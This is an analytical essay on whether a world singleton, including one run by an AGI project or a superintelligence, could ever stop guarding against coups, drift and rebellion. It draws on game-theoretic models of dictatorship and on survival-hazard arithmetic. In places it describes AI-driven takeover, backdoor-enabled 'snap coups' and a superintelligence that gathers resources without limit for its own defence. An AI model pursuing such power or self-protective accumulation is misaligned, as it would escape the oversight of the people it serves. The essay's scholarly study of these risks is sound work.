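# Would a world power without rivals ever be safe from threats within?

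## What a world singleton is and why its security might never be settled

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with a single member. On his definition, the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if an independent space colony were close enough to challenge it. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

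The definition covers more than world government in the ordinary sense. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could thwart its plans. Bostrom adds that if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and everyone who held them would together count as the agency. He also says a moral code could be a singleton if it required its followers to favour one another and they could detect cheats well enough that holdouts found it worthwhile to join.

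A singleton also doesn't have to be one mind or one faction. Bostrom (1998) wrote in a mailing-list message that the concept "does not imply a unity of mind", and the later paper allows for an enormous variety of independent agents inside a singleton, each with its own goals, as in a liberal democracy. So a world with one agency at the top may still contain generals, ministries, provinces, parties and a great many AI systems, all with some power and some aims of their own.

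No such order has ever existed, but interest in the idea has grown because advanced AI might produce one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the tasks people do) might become a world government without anyone founding one. The project's board would control the AI. If the AI improved quickly enough, the board could disarm other militaries, block competing projects and take control of resources in space. The note treats this as a possibility worth planning for and offers no forecast.

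On a strict reading of Bostrom's definition, a singleton is safe from its own people for as long as it remains a singleton, because the ability to prevent internal threats is part of what the word means. A world government that its own officers could overthrow at will would not be a singleton. The definition doesn't specify how much a singleton would have to use or give up to keep that ability.

In the last lines of the paper, Bostrom writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies developed far enough to let it stop internal challenges from emerging. He attaches no probability to this. His remark is also compatible with almost any security cost. A singleton could last forever whether its security cost nothing after the first decade, took a tenth of output every year, or doubled in cost every century.

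Later writers disagree about how hard the task would be. One post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, argues that a world government could preserve itself more easily than other governments because it would have no outside threats, though it might well over-reach and promise more than it could deliver. Another, *Will World Government Rot?*, asks whether global governance would decay from within, as firms, empires and legal systems tend to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) observes that a state could win a race to superintelligence and still be unable to keep itself stable, especially if it is a democracy.

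Having no outsiders would also help a singleton's internal security. Bostrom notes that in a world of many states, others can overtake or invade a badly run state, its people can emigrate, and the example of better societies can inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Its rebels would have no foreign refuge or model. Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states cannot shield their future leaders from outside influences, but a singleton's future leaders would encounter none.

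Still, most of the historical causes of collapse are internal. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of totalitarian regimes to external competition, internal resistance and failed successions. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a report on how institutions might last for a very long time, lists four causes: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social changes that favour new values, and internal rebellion. Defeating every other state would remove only external competition and foreign intervention from these lists.

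### Why a satisfied ruler might keep gathering resources

Accumulation here means continuing to gather resources beyond what the ruler wants for other purposes. Security could be a reason to do this, because a ruler who has everything else it wants may still not feel sure of keeping what it has.

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of this argument in *Leviathan* in 1651. He attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He thought this came not only from greed but also from people's inability to be sure of keeping the means to live well that they already have without acquiring more. Kings, whose power is greatest, therefore work to secure it "at home by laws, or abroad by wars". A singleton would have no foreign powers to fight, but it would still have to secure its power at home.

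Hobbes also thought it reasonable for a man to master others until he sees "no other power great enough to endanger him". A singleton seems to have reached that point. But earlier in the same chapter, Hobbes argued that the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others who face the same danger. If that is right, having no equal does not prove that a power is safe. A king's bodyguard, for example, can kill him without being a rival power.

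The modern argument comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no competitors might keep gathering resources indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns. People gather much of their wealth for social reasons such as status, but a superintelligence could have other reasons to want more. With mature technology, it could use basic resources to serve almost any goal, and put extra matter and energy into backup systems and defences. Expansion would also take little effort, since an agent would need to build only one self-copying probe to settle a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would therefore have reason to harvest resources from beyond it, to build ever stronger defences around the planet.

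Impatience would not stop it. If the controller discounts the future at rate r, a benefit V arriving after t years is worth Ve^(−rt) today. The cost C of a probe launched at that time shrinks by the same factor, to Ce^(−rt), so the comparison between V and C is the same at every date, apart from a constant that allows for the delay between launch and return. A modest goal would not stop it either. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep using further resources to check that there really are 32, as long as it has no better use for those resources.

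This argument is stronger for resources that are easy to acquire than for internal threats. Defending a perimeter keeps outsiders out, but a larger domain contains more officials and machines, any of which might turn against the singleton. Fear of insiders can restrain a singleton as well as motivate it to expand. Bostrom partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he allows that a singleton unsure of its own stability might decline to develop technologies that would make rebellion easier or its break-up more destructive.

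The argument also matters only for controllers whose other wants can be satisfied. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, notes that self-interested wants usually show rapidly diminishing returns, but that someone could coherently want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want galaxies as a collector wants coins. Such a controller would keep accumulating even if it were perfectly safe. Other controllers may run out of such wants. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) raises the possibility that advanced societies would on the whole have no incentive to colonise entire galaxies, which might help to explain why astronomers see no sign of them. Security is then the most obvious remaining motive, so whether these controllers stop accumulating could depend on whether they ever stop guarding against threats.

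### The threats from inside

An internal threat is anything inside the singleton's domain that could remove it, split it or change its goals. Guarding means all the resources the singleton spends on preventing such threats, including surveillance, policing, payments for loyalty and checks on AI agents. Five kinds of threat recur in the literature.

A coup is an illegal seizure of power by people inside the ruling apparatus. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system uses it to subvert every other authority, perhaps through a backdoor that a single engineer inserted.

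Factional defection is quieter and happens when a group the ruler depends on withdraws its support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that it is hard for any regime to ensure that its supporters always stay loyal.

Drift occurs when the goals that an agent or institution acts on change over time in ways its founders did not intend. This can happen without anyone plotting it. For example, AI agents that keep learning while they enforce a singleton's laws might come to enforce something else.

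A succession crisis is a struggle over who rules next, and it can begin well before the ruler dies or leaves. Rebellion comes from subjects who hold no office and rise against the political order as a whole.

A human dictator faces all five, but not every singleton does. A machine does not grow old, but its copies can drift. A shared moral code has no government to overthrow, so drift is probably its main danger. A world republic is designed to change governments, so the threat to it would be someone who cancelled the next election.

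### Three possible answers

The first possibility is that guarding ends. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that future rulers may be able to choose the preferences of the beings they create, and that a ruler who knows for certain that the citizens will never rebel has no need to watch them. This argument depends almost entirely on that certainty. The same essay describes how AI might enforce a constitution indefinitely, partly by reloading the original AI from storage to check whether its successors have kept their goals. Checking them this way is still a form of guarding, though it may require few resources.

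The second possibility is level upkeep, where guarding never ends but its cost stays constant, either in absolute terms or as a share of output. The third is that guarding keeps growing, in which case it matters what is growing and why.

If guarding takes a fixed amount or a fixed fraction of a singleton's output, the singleton has to produce more, but the total it needs is still finite, so it can eventually stop expanding. For example, a singleton might want 80 units of output a year for everything except guarding. If guarding takes a flat 10 units, the singleton can stop expanding once it produces 90. If guarding takes a tenth of output, it can stop at about 89, and if guarding takes half, it can stop at 160.

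Growth in the total resources used for guarding is harder to interpret. Suppose output starts at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, while guarding starts at 10 and grows by 1 percent. After a century guarding takes 2.7 times as much as it did, but its share of output has fallen from 10 percent to under 4. Whether the controller could then stop expanding depends on why guarding grew. If there were more people, places and machines to watch, guarding will level off when the domain stops growing. But it will keep growing if the threats themselves improve with time, as plotters learn and errors pile up in copied systems. In that case, had the singleton held its output at 100 from the start, guarding would have doubled to 20 in about 70 years. If other wants took the remaining 80, the controller would then have to give up some of them, live with more danger, or start gathering resources again.

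If guarding takes a rising share of output, growth can even reduce what is left for other uses. For example, if guarding uses the square of output divided by 400, an output of 100 leaves 75 units for other uses, an output of 200 leaves 100, and an output of 300 leaves 75 again. Past 200, each extra unit of output adds more than one unit to what guarding uses. Internal threats would then limit how much is worth accumulating, and a sensible controller would not go past that limit.

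So a singleton would have to keep gathering resources only if what it needed to stay safe at a fixed size kept growing. Bostrom's argument adds a case in which the controller continues without having to, because collecting resources takes almost no effort and each addition makes it very slightly safer. On his account, even this eventually ends, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries everything not yet collected out of reach. It could end much sooner, because the purpose of collecting more is to lower the annual hazard, the probability that the singleton falls in a given year if it has survived until then. If another thousand star systems would not lower that probability, safety gives the controller no reason to collect them, however frightened it remains.

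## Models of rulers, allies and guards who can turn on each other

How much a singleton can lower its annual hazard depends on the people and machines it relies on, and on what each would gain by turning against it. Economists and political scientists have used game theory to study the same problem in ordinary dictatorships. The modeller specifies what each of a few players can do, what they know and how much they value each outcome, then looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own.

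A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and which assumption to drop if the conclusion looks wrong. It can't give the odds of a coup against a real ruler. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists who built the loyalty model below calls it a "toy model", which, like the models of the atom in school physics, gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. In their survey of the field, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), Egorov and Sonin also warn against mistaking a game between a dictator and one subordinate for a description of a dictatorship.

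Nobody designed these models for a singleton. Nearly all the states they describe had neighbours, so each model's result may change when there are none. Scholars also classify threats differently. Svolik (2012) separates the threat a dictator faces from the masses, which he calls the problem of authoritarian control, from the threat posed by the elites who share in ruling, which he calls the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. Egorov and Sonin call a revolution an external threat because it comes from outside the ruling circle, but in a singleton it would be an internal one.

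### Able ministers and loyal ones

In Egorov and Sonin's own model, a ruler faces a challenge, such as a plot or a wave of protest, and needs a lieutenant to judge how dangerous it is. With probability θ the challenge is weak and would fail anyway, so money spent fighting it is wasted. With probability 1 − θ it is strong, and then it succeeds only if the lieutenant sides with the challengers.

The lieutenant always recognises a strong challenge, but he recognises a weak one only with probability λ and otherwise mistakes it for a strong one. A less competent lieutenant has a lower λ and so raises more false alarms. The ruler chooses how competent a lieutenant to hire, and the challengers then offer the lieutenant a bribe b.

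If the lieutenant stays loyal, he collects a wage, which the model sets at zero. If he betrays the ruler and the challenge is strong, he collects the bribe. If the challenge turns out to be weak, the ruler survives and punishes him, at a cost to him of c. A fallen ruler can punish nobody, and this is what separates the problem from an ordinary employment contract with a court behind it. A lieutenant who thinks the challenge is weak never betrays. One who thinks it is strong betrays when

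b > c(1 − λ)θ / (1 − θ).

The right-hand side shrinks as λ rises, so a more competent lieutenant will switch sides for a smaller bribe, because he can trust his own judgment of the situation. A less competent one knows that he may be wrong that the ruler is in danger, and so may betray a ruler who stays in power.

Suppose that four in five challenges are weak and that punishment is as bad for the lieutenant as losing 10. A mediocre lieutenant who recognises half of the weak challenges won't betray the ruler for a bribe below 20. A very able one who recognises nine in ten will accept any bribe above 4. If the bribe is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 40, the ruler's chance of falling to a given challenge is 10 percent with the mediocre lieutenant and 18 percent with the able one. The chance of a false alarm is 40 percent with the mediocre lieutenant and 8 percent with the able one.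 A ruler who fears losing power more than wasting money will hire the mediocre lieutenant, and will then be less well informed about everything else too.

There is some evidence that rulers behave this way. Egorov and Sonin cite a study which found that China's Cultural Revolution replaced the most competent members of the elite with mediocre people. They also cite Daniel Mattingly's analysis of 12,000 appointments in the People's Liberation Army. He concluded that when an autocratic regime's worries shifted from foreign threats to domestic ones, it appointed fewer officers with combat experience and more who were politically loyal. A singleton would have only domestic worries. But another study in the survey found that the Chinese Communist Party after Mao avoided the problem by rotating officials between jobs and promoting them within the party, although a further one found that nepotism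 still counted for a lot in its highest tier.

The formula does not include foreign states, so abolishing them would not change the lieutenant's price unless foreigners had been paying the bribes. If every challenger disappeared, the lieutenant would have nobody to betray the ruler to, and the ruler could safely hire the ablest person available.

In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach previews a newer model, developed with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the threat comes from the ruler's own agent rather than an outsider. The ruler first decides whether to have a right-hand man at all. Some rulers do better without one, as Idi Amin did in Uganda, because the share of the spoils needed to prevent a coup would exceed anything a deputy could contribute. This is more likely when the ruler is incompetent or the rewards of holding power are large. Other rulers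 choose someone neither too able nor too incompetent, which is how Gehlbach describes Stalin's choice of Molotov. Only very capable rulers can take on very capable deputies, and then only if the right person is available.

The rewards of ruling a singleton would be about as large as rewards can get, so on this account its ruler would tend to trust no deputy with anything important. In both models, much of the harm from guarding against betrayal is bad government, which would hardly show up in a security budget. The ruler also has to decide again with every appointment how far to trust a deputy.

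### Guards strong enough to take over

The guardianship dilemma is that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove that ruler. In the usual account, a ruler must either build a strong army and risk a coup or keep a weak one and risk defeat by someone else. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, object that this account leaves out what happens to the plotters after a coup. When soldiers overthrew the government of Mali in March 2012, they became responsible for dealing with the Tuareg rebellion they had been fighting.

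Their model has a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses which social group the general comes from, how competent he is and how many resources he gets. Let x be the general's fighting strength, his competence multiplied by his resources, on a scale where the ruler's own defences have strength 1. A coup succeeds with probability x/(x + 1). After the general has decided, a threat of size T arrives. If he is still in place, whether as loyal servant or new ruler, he defeats it with probability x/(x + T). Ruling is worth 1 to him, loyal service is worth b, and defeat of any kind is worth 0. Attempting a coup costs him c. He rebels if

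[x/(x + T)] × [x/(x + 1)] − c > b × [x/(x + T)],

which rearranges to

T < (x/c) × [x/(x + 1) − b − c].

So the general stays loyal if the threat is large enough. McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with b = 0.25 and c = 0.30. With those values and no threat, a coup is worth 0.45 to a general of strength 3 and loyalty is worth 0.25, so he rebels. Facing a threat of size 4, he has only a 43 percent chance of surviving it, whoever rules. A coup is then worth about 0.02 and loyalty about 0.11, so he stays loyal. He switches from rebellion to loyalty at a threat of size 2.

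If the ruler knows the size of the threat, there are no coups in equilibrium, because she never builds a force too large to stay loyal. That limit is about 2.2 for a threat of size 1 and about 4.5 for a threat of size 4. In the paper's example, where the general is 16 times as competent as the ruler, she would ideally like a force of strength 3 against the smaller threat and 4 against the larger, so the limit constrains her only when the threat is smaller.

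Coups become possible again when the general knows the size of the threat and the ruler has to guess. Suppose she expects a threat of size 4 and gives him a force of strength 4. If he knows that the threat is really 1, he takes over. Suppose instead that she expects a threat of 1 and gives him a force of only 2.2. If the threat is really 4, that force has about a 35 percent chance of defeating it, while a force of 4 would have had an even chance. McMahon and Slantchev infer that coups should be most likely after long periods of peace, because nothing happens to bring the ruler's estimate closer to the general's. They cite studies that found fewer coups during wars and international crises. Those findings fit their account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that an army at the front has fewer opportunities to march on the capital.

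### Whether peace makes the guards more dangerous

Removing the threat makes a coup more attractive to a general of given strength. With T at zero, the largest safe force in the example falls to about 1.2, barely more than the ruler's own defences. But the ruler also has less use for a general. When the threat is negligible, the ruler may hire nobody, which rules out a military coup. A singleton facing neither foreign enemies nor rebels could therefore send its soldiers home, which is about as close as the model comes to ending the need for guards.

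Getting there would be hard, because T includes domestic threats. McMahon and Slantchev define an external threat as anything from outside the government that endangers the ruler, and a world power would still have subjects who could do so. The remaining threat might well be small but real, in the range where the ruler needs guards but has to keep them weak. It would also be hard to measure. Everyone would know that the foreign threat was zero, but the ruler would have to rely on the security services for estimates of the domestic threat, and they might have reasons to misreport it.

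The model also assumes that the ruler's own defences have a fixed strength of 1 and never rebel. McMahon and Slantchev justify this by supposing that the ruler has already done everything possible about dangers inside the palace. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it leaves out much of the problem for a singleton, since somebody has to staff those defences too.

Another assumption is that the general gets nothing if the outside threat wins. This is plausible when the threat is an invading army, but a revolutionary government may need soldiers and keep the old ones on. A general who expects that can stand aside, so he has much less reason to be loyal during an uprising than during an invasion. This assumption matters more for a singleton than in ordinary politics, because uprisings are the only kind of outside threat a singleton has left.

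In the same equations, gathering resources can make guards more dangerous by enlarging the prize. The values of b and c are fractions of what ruling is worth to the general. Suppose the singleton grows until ruling is worth twice as much to the general, while his pay and his fear of punishment stay the same. Both fractions halve, and with no outside threat the largest safe force drops from about 1.2 to about 0.4. The ruler could raise the guards' pay in proportion to the prize. The effect would also fade if extra wealth stopped mattering to a potential usurper, as it might for someone who wants a palace but not a second galaxy.

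McMahon and Slantchev disagree with Egorov and Sonin about whom a ruler should hire. In their model the ruler always picks the most competent general available, preferably from a privileged group with little to gain from a coup, and controls him by limiting his resources. Competence costs nothing and troops are expensive, so it makes no sense to hire an incompetent general and give him more soldiers. They also find it odd that competence in Egorov and Sonin's model has nothing to do with winning battles. I think the two models fit different jobs, though, because a ruler can limit how many tanks an able general has, but it is much harder to limit what an able intelligence chief knows.

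### Allies who can no longer rebel

A ruler also depends on party bosses, governors and the heads of great families. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models the bargain between a dictator and this ruling coalition. The dictator can use the advantages of office to gain power at the allies' expense, and the allies' only real means of holding the dictator to the bargain is the threat of a coup. No court has authority over both sides, so political influence has to rest on a credible threat of violence.

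Suppose, for illustration, that the spoils of rule are 100 units a year and the allies receive 40. A successful coup would give them 60 and a failed one nothing, and they have a 40 percent chance of success. Rebelling is then worth 24 to them on average, less than the 40 they already receive, so they don't rebel. They would rebel if the ruler cut their share to 10, and a ruler who knows this doesn't make the cut. But if the ruler gains enough control over appointments and weapons to reduce their chance of success to 10 percent, rebelling is worth only 6, and they will accept a cut to 10.

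Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies' threat to rebel still restrains the dictator, and "established" once the dictator is too strong for that threat to work. A dictatorship can move from the first to the second without a rebellion. Suppose the ruler cuts both the allies' income and their chance of winning a rebellion from 40 to 35, then to 30, then to 25. At each step, the allies do better by accepting the cut than by rebelling. Allies who look ahead would rebel at the first cut, but only if they noticed it and agreed that more would follow.

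Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that parties, committees of notables and even parliaments can make power-sharing in dictatorships more stable, although it still depends on the allies' ability to rebel. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) similarly argue in a literature review that a power-sharing deal needs a means of enforcement as well as a division of the spoils.

A singleton's allies would have no foreign patron or refuge, so they would be less likely to succeed in turning on the ruler than equally strong allies elsewhere, and the ruler would become established sooner. The ruler could then pay less for loyalty, 10 units instead of 40 in the example. Guarding against this one kind of threat, factional defection, would shrink by itself.

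However, this safety belongs to the individual dictator. When an established dictator dies, the successor may have to start again with allies who can still pose a threat. Naming an heir beforehand is also dangerous. And guards control whatever force allows the ruler to ignore the allies, and they weigh their own interests.

For a world republic, the model has almost the opposite meaning. The republic's constitution lasts only while legislators, judges and provinces can still stop the chief executive, so a change from contested to established rule would end the republic. To prevent that, it would have to watch indefinitely for even small reductions in their power to do so.

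### Why purges can stop

Daron Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin showed that members of a ruling group who can destroy one another will not necessarily do so until only one is left. In their model, which the 2026 survey presents in simplified form, each faction has a known amount of power. Any group with more than half of the total can eliminate the rest and divide their power among its own members. Promises are not binding, so a faction that helps with one purge may be the target of the next, and every faction knows this.

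By definition, a single faction is stable, and a larger group is stable if no smaller stable group within it holds a majority of the power. Two unequal factions are never stable together, because the stronger can eliminate the weaker.

Three factions with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 can be safe from one another even if they hate each other. No faction has a majority of the 12 units, but any two do. The 3 and the 4 could combine to remove the 5, but the 4 would then be stronger than the 3 and would remove it next, so the 3 refuses. If the 5 proposes a purge to either of the others, that faction refuses for the same reason. In every possible conspiracy, the weaker partner would be the next victim, so it needs the third faction to survive.

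Adding a faction of strength 10 brings the total to 22. The new faction is the strongest of the four, but the other three remove it. Together they have a strength of 12, which is a majority, and they know that they will not turn on each other afterwards.

Adding a faction of strength 20 makes the group stable again. The other four have a combined strength of 22, enough to remove it, but only if the faction of 10 takes part. That faction would refuse, because the other three would then turn on it. The new faction can't remove anyone alone, and no other faction will help it, since it would dominate whatever group was left. When all factions are equally strong, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable.

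Acemoglu and his co-authors use the five-faction case to explain Stalin's succession. Stalin is the faction with power 20, and Lavrenty Beria, the security chief, is the one with 10. Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin are the small factions. Stalin's death made the group unstable, and the three removed Beria. The case fits these events well, but Acemoglu and his co-authors chose the numbers to match them. Within five years, Khrushchev had also pushed Malenkov and Bulganin out of the leadership. A faction's power can change, and holding the top office tends to increase it.

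The survey has a version that allows for this. The factions again start at 3, 4 and 5 units, the leader's faction gains one unit each period, and each change of leader causes a small fixed loss. If the faction of 5 leads, it grows to 6 and then to 7. At 8, it would be stronger than the other two combined, who have 7, and could eliminate them. So they vote it out when it reaches 7 and install the weakest faction, which would have to grow the most before it could do the same. Egorov and Sonin offer this as an explanation of how the Institutional Revolutionary Party in Mexico and, for a time, the Chinese Communist Party managed to rotate their leaders.

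If the same arithmetic continues, the new leader starts at 3 and can rule for 8 periods before it matches the other two combined. The next leader can rule for 14 periods, and the ones after that for 22 and 36. Each extra unit matters less as the totals grow, so in a long-lived singleton, changes of leader would become rarer and the average loss they cause per period would fall towards zero. If the leader instead gained a fixed percentage of all power, changes would come at roughly regular intervals forever, and the average loss would stay level. In both cases, the factions have to keep judging each other's strength correctly.

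This model has no outside enemy, so it is the closest of the five to a singleton's situation. It may even suit a singleton better than it suits real states, because it assumes that the winners of a purge absorb all of the victims' power. A country with enemies on its border risks losing the next war if it shoots its generals, a risk a singleton wouldn't face.

History can matter as well as strength. In another model from the survey, the winner of each struggle for power decides whether to kill the loser. Killing removes a challenger for the next period, but it also gives the winner a reputation as a killer, which makes a later victor less willing to spare him. Either sparing or executing losers can become a self-sustaining habit, and a ruler who inherits the habit of executing them can't easily abandon it, even though everyone would be better off. So two singletons with identical institutions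 might purge at different rates for centuries because their founders treated the first person they defeated differently.

### What frightened subjects hide

In the economist Ronald Wintrobe's work from the 1990s, a ruler divides resources between repression and benefits, and subjects decide whether to support the regime. Repression gives everyone a reason to claim to be loyal, even people who aren't, so the ruler learns little from these claims and can't tell whom to pay and whom to fear. Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma.

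Harsh rule can leave a ruler with more hidden enemies. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 officials, 200 are hostile. Under a mild ruler, half of the hostile officials complain openly, and the other 100 are hidden among 900 who seem content, or one in nine. Under a harsh ruler, only 10 dare to complain, and 190 are hidden among 990, or nearly one in five. Harshness may still work, because frightened opponents may also find it harder to organise, but the ruler can no longer tell whether it is working.

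Egorov and Sonin give well-known examples of dictators who misjudged the public mood. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass meeting in Romania to display his support, and the film shows his surprise when the crowd turned on him. Hosni Mubarak seemed unaware of how unpopular he was in Egypt the day before he lost power. These cases show that the mistake can be fatal, but not how common it is, because nobody lists the dictators who made it and stayed in power.

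A ruler has two main ways to learn more about discontent. One is a free press, but subjects read it too and learn how many others share their views. The other is secret police, who report only to the ruler but must be given a share of power and spoils. They would also know more than the ruler about how serious the domestic threat was, which is the condition under which guards rebel in McMahon and Slantchev's model. Strengthening the secret police to learn more about subjects can therefore increase the risk that the police themselves rebel.

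A third way is to be rich enough not to need the information. Egorov and Sonin, with Sergei Guriev, found that dictatorships with more oil have less media freedom. A poor dictator needs a fairly free press to keep the bureaucracy honest, but a rich one can get by while poorly informed. A singleton would have the whole world's resources and might use them in the same way. The harsh ruler in the example can't identify the 190 hidden enemies, but could pay all 990 officials to stay quiet. Ignorance therefore gives even a satisfied ruler a reason to gather more resources than it otherwise wants, but only until it has enough to pay everyone.

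Benefits can also deter revolt. In a standard model of revolution that the survey describes, success is worth 1 to each participant and staying at home is worth a. Each citizen has only a rough idea of the regime's strength, which determines what fraction of the population must rise to bring it down. The regime falls if its strength is below 1 − a. When staying at home is worth 0.3, any regime weaker than 0.7 falls, but when it is worth 0.8, only regimes weaker than 0.2 fall. As the value of staying at home approaches that of a successful revolution, the danger of a popular uprising disappears, and the ruler doesn't need to know who the malcontents are.

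Propaganda also helps, within limits. Suppose subjects want to keep a strong ruler and remove a weak one, and think there is a 30 percent chance that theirs is strong. Without further news, they would revolt. Now suppose the ruler can commit to a press that always reports a strong ruler as strong, and reports a weak one as strong three-sevenths of the time. After a favourable report, strength and weakness are equally likely, which is just enough to prevent a revolt. Favourable reports arrive 60 percent of the time. If the press lied more often, its favourable reports would no longer prevent a revolt, so in this model propaganda can at most double the ruler's chance of support from the 30 percent it would be with a truthful press.

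With no foreign countries, a singleton's subjects would have no foreign broadcasts to contradict the official version. The survey cites evidence from East Germany that viewers with access to Western television turned against censorship when they could detect misinformation. But the ruler would also lose the foreign press as a source, and would hear about the state of the world only from people with reasons to flatter.

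### Where guarding stops in the models, and why

Under the dictator's dilemma and the trade-off between loyalty and competence, the need to guard against betrayal has no natural end. It lasts as long as the ruler depends on other people's reports and those people can profit from betrayal. In Svolik's model, by contrast, an established dictator can stop doing most of what he once did to keep his allies loyal, and in the coalition model some groups stop purging altogether. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler can do without guards if the threat is known to be negligible, but otherwise needs a force of a certain size for as long as the threat lasts.

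Mortality matters most in models where power can settle into a lasting arrangement. Stalin's death upset the balance among his lieutenants, and the death of an established dictator reopens the power-sharing bargain. A ruler who never died could remain established, and a stable set of factions could remain stable if their relative strengths didn't change. But an immortal ruler would still need a lieutenant to judge threats, and would still hear flattery from frightened subjects.

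The importance of human guards depends on an assumption in McMahon and Slantchev's paper that every general would like to rule. Formally, b + c < 1, where b is the value of loyal service to the guards, c is the cost of a coup and 1 is the value of ruling. If loyal service were worth at least as much to the guards as ruling minus the cost of a coup, they would never rebel, however strong they were and however peaceful the world. Few rulers could reward a human general that well. Replacing human guards with AI that had no wish to rule would resolve the guardianship dilemma, but only if the ruler had read the AI's wishes correctly.

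Of the assumptions in these models, private information matters most. If the ruler could see how serious each challenge was, the lieutenant would have no private knowledge to exploit. If the ruler knew the threat as well as the general did, there would be no coups in equilibrium, and if subjects' real opinions were visible, there would be no dictator's dilemma. Perfect surveillance would still not end every danger. The factions in the coalition model know everything about each other but still purge one another, because none of them can make a credible promise. Binding promises would remove that danger, but it isn't obvious who would enforce them in a world with nobody above the ruling group.

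None of the five models has internal threats that grow without limit while the singleton stays the same size. Getting that result would require adding something they leave out, such as plotters who learn from each failed attempt. Without such an addition, the models support at most a constant level of guarding. The clearest link they offer between guarding and accumulation is that greater wealth puts a ruler in more danger, because a richer throne is worth more to whoever takes it.

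## How much guarding a very long rule would need

Guarding that is adequate for a ten-year reign may be hopeless for a million-year one, because small yearly risks accumulate. If the annual hazard stays at h, the chance of surviving T years is about e^(−hT). For that chance to be 90 percent, h must be about 0.105/T. To have this chance of lasting a century, a singleton must keep the hazard to about 1 in 950 a year. The limit is about 1 in 95,000 for 10,000 years and about 1 in 9.5 million for a million years. Raising the chance of survival to 99 percent requires a hazard about ten times lower in each case.

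At a hazard of 5 percent a year, by comparison, half of all singletons would fall within 14 years and fewer than one in a hundred would last a century. Natural hazards could also keep a singleton from reaching the million-year target. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural hazard of human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. If the true figure is close to that ceiling, a human singleton would have only about a one-in-three chance of lasting a million years, even if nobody plotted against it. Its ruler would gain little by reducing the internal hazard far below the natural one.

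A world power with any constant hazard above zero, meaning a fixed chance of falling each year, will eventually fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a civilisation has some chance of never falling only if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite total, so the hazard has to keep shrinking. It doesn't have to start extremely low. A world power whose hazard is 1 in 1,900 a year in its first century, and halves every century after that, has a 90 percent chance of lasting forever.

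One great effort at the start would not be enough to secure a very long rule. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that people valuing efforts to prevent extinction mistakenly focus on cumulative risk instead of risk per period. The difference also matters for a singleton. If it has a steady 1 in 950 chance of falling each year, it will last 950 years on average, and a century of perfect safety would raise that only to 1,050.

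### What extra safety might cost

Nobody has measured how much guarding would reduce a world power's hazard, so the cost curves here are illustrations. Suppose an unguarded world power has a hazard of 5 percent a year, and each 1 percent of output spent on guarding cuts it tenfold. Lasting a century would then take about 1.7 percent of output, and lasting a million years about 5.7 percent. Each tenfold increase in that time adds one percentage point, so even a trillion years would take less than 12 percent.

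This curve is reasonable if guarding consists of independent checks. If each check catches nine in ten of the plots that earlier checks missed, each one cuts the hazard tenfold.

But guarding may work more like patrolling. If a plot's chance of success depends on how long it goes unnoticed, doubling the patrols may only halve the hazard. If the hazard is inversely proportional to spending in this way, the million-year target needs 10,000 times the spending of the century target. A singleton that could meet the century target with 1.7 percent of its output would need about 170 times its whole output to meet the million-year target.

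The table shows the percentage of output that must go to guarding for a 90 percent chance of survival. The two middle curves start from the same percentage for the first century.

| How the hazard responds to guarding | A century | 10,000 years | A million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 1 percent of output cuts it tenfold | 1.7 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| It falls with the square of spending | 1.7 | 17 | 170 |
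| It falls in proportion to spending | 1.7 | 170 | 17,000 |
| Tenfold cuts, but never below 1 in 100,000 a year | 1.7 | 5.0 | impossible |

On the first curve, a ruler whose other wants are satisfied has almost no reason to accumulate more for safety, but on the third the ruler has a very strong reason, because only a far larger economy could pay for the guards. Even then, growth helps only if resources increase faster than the number of potential plotters, since otherwise the ruler has no more guarding per plotter than before.

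In the last row of the table, a single cause can defeat all the guards at once. With a floor of 1 in 100,000 a year, no amount of spending gives the singleton better than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this kind of fault a common-mode error in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), where he warned that adding security forces to nuclear facilities could make them less secure.

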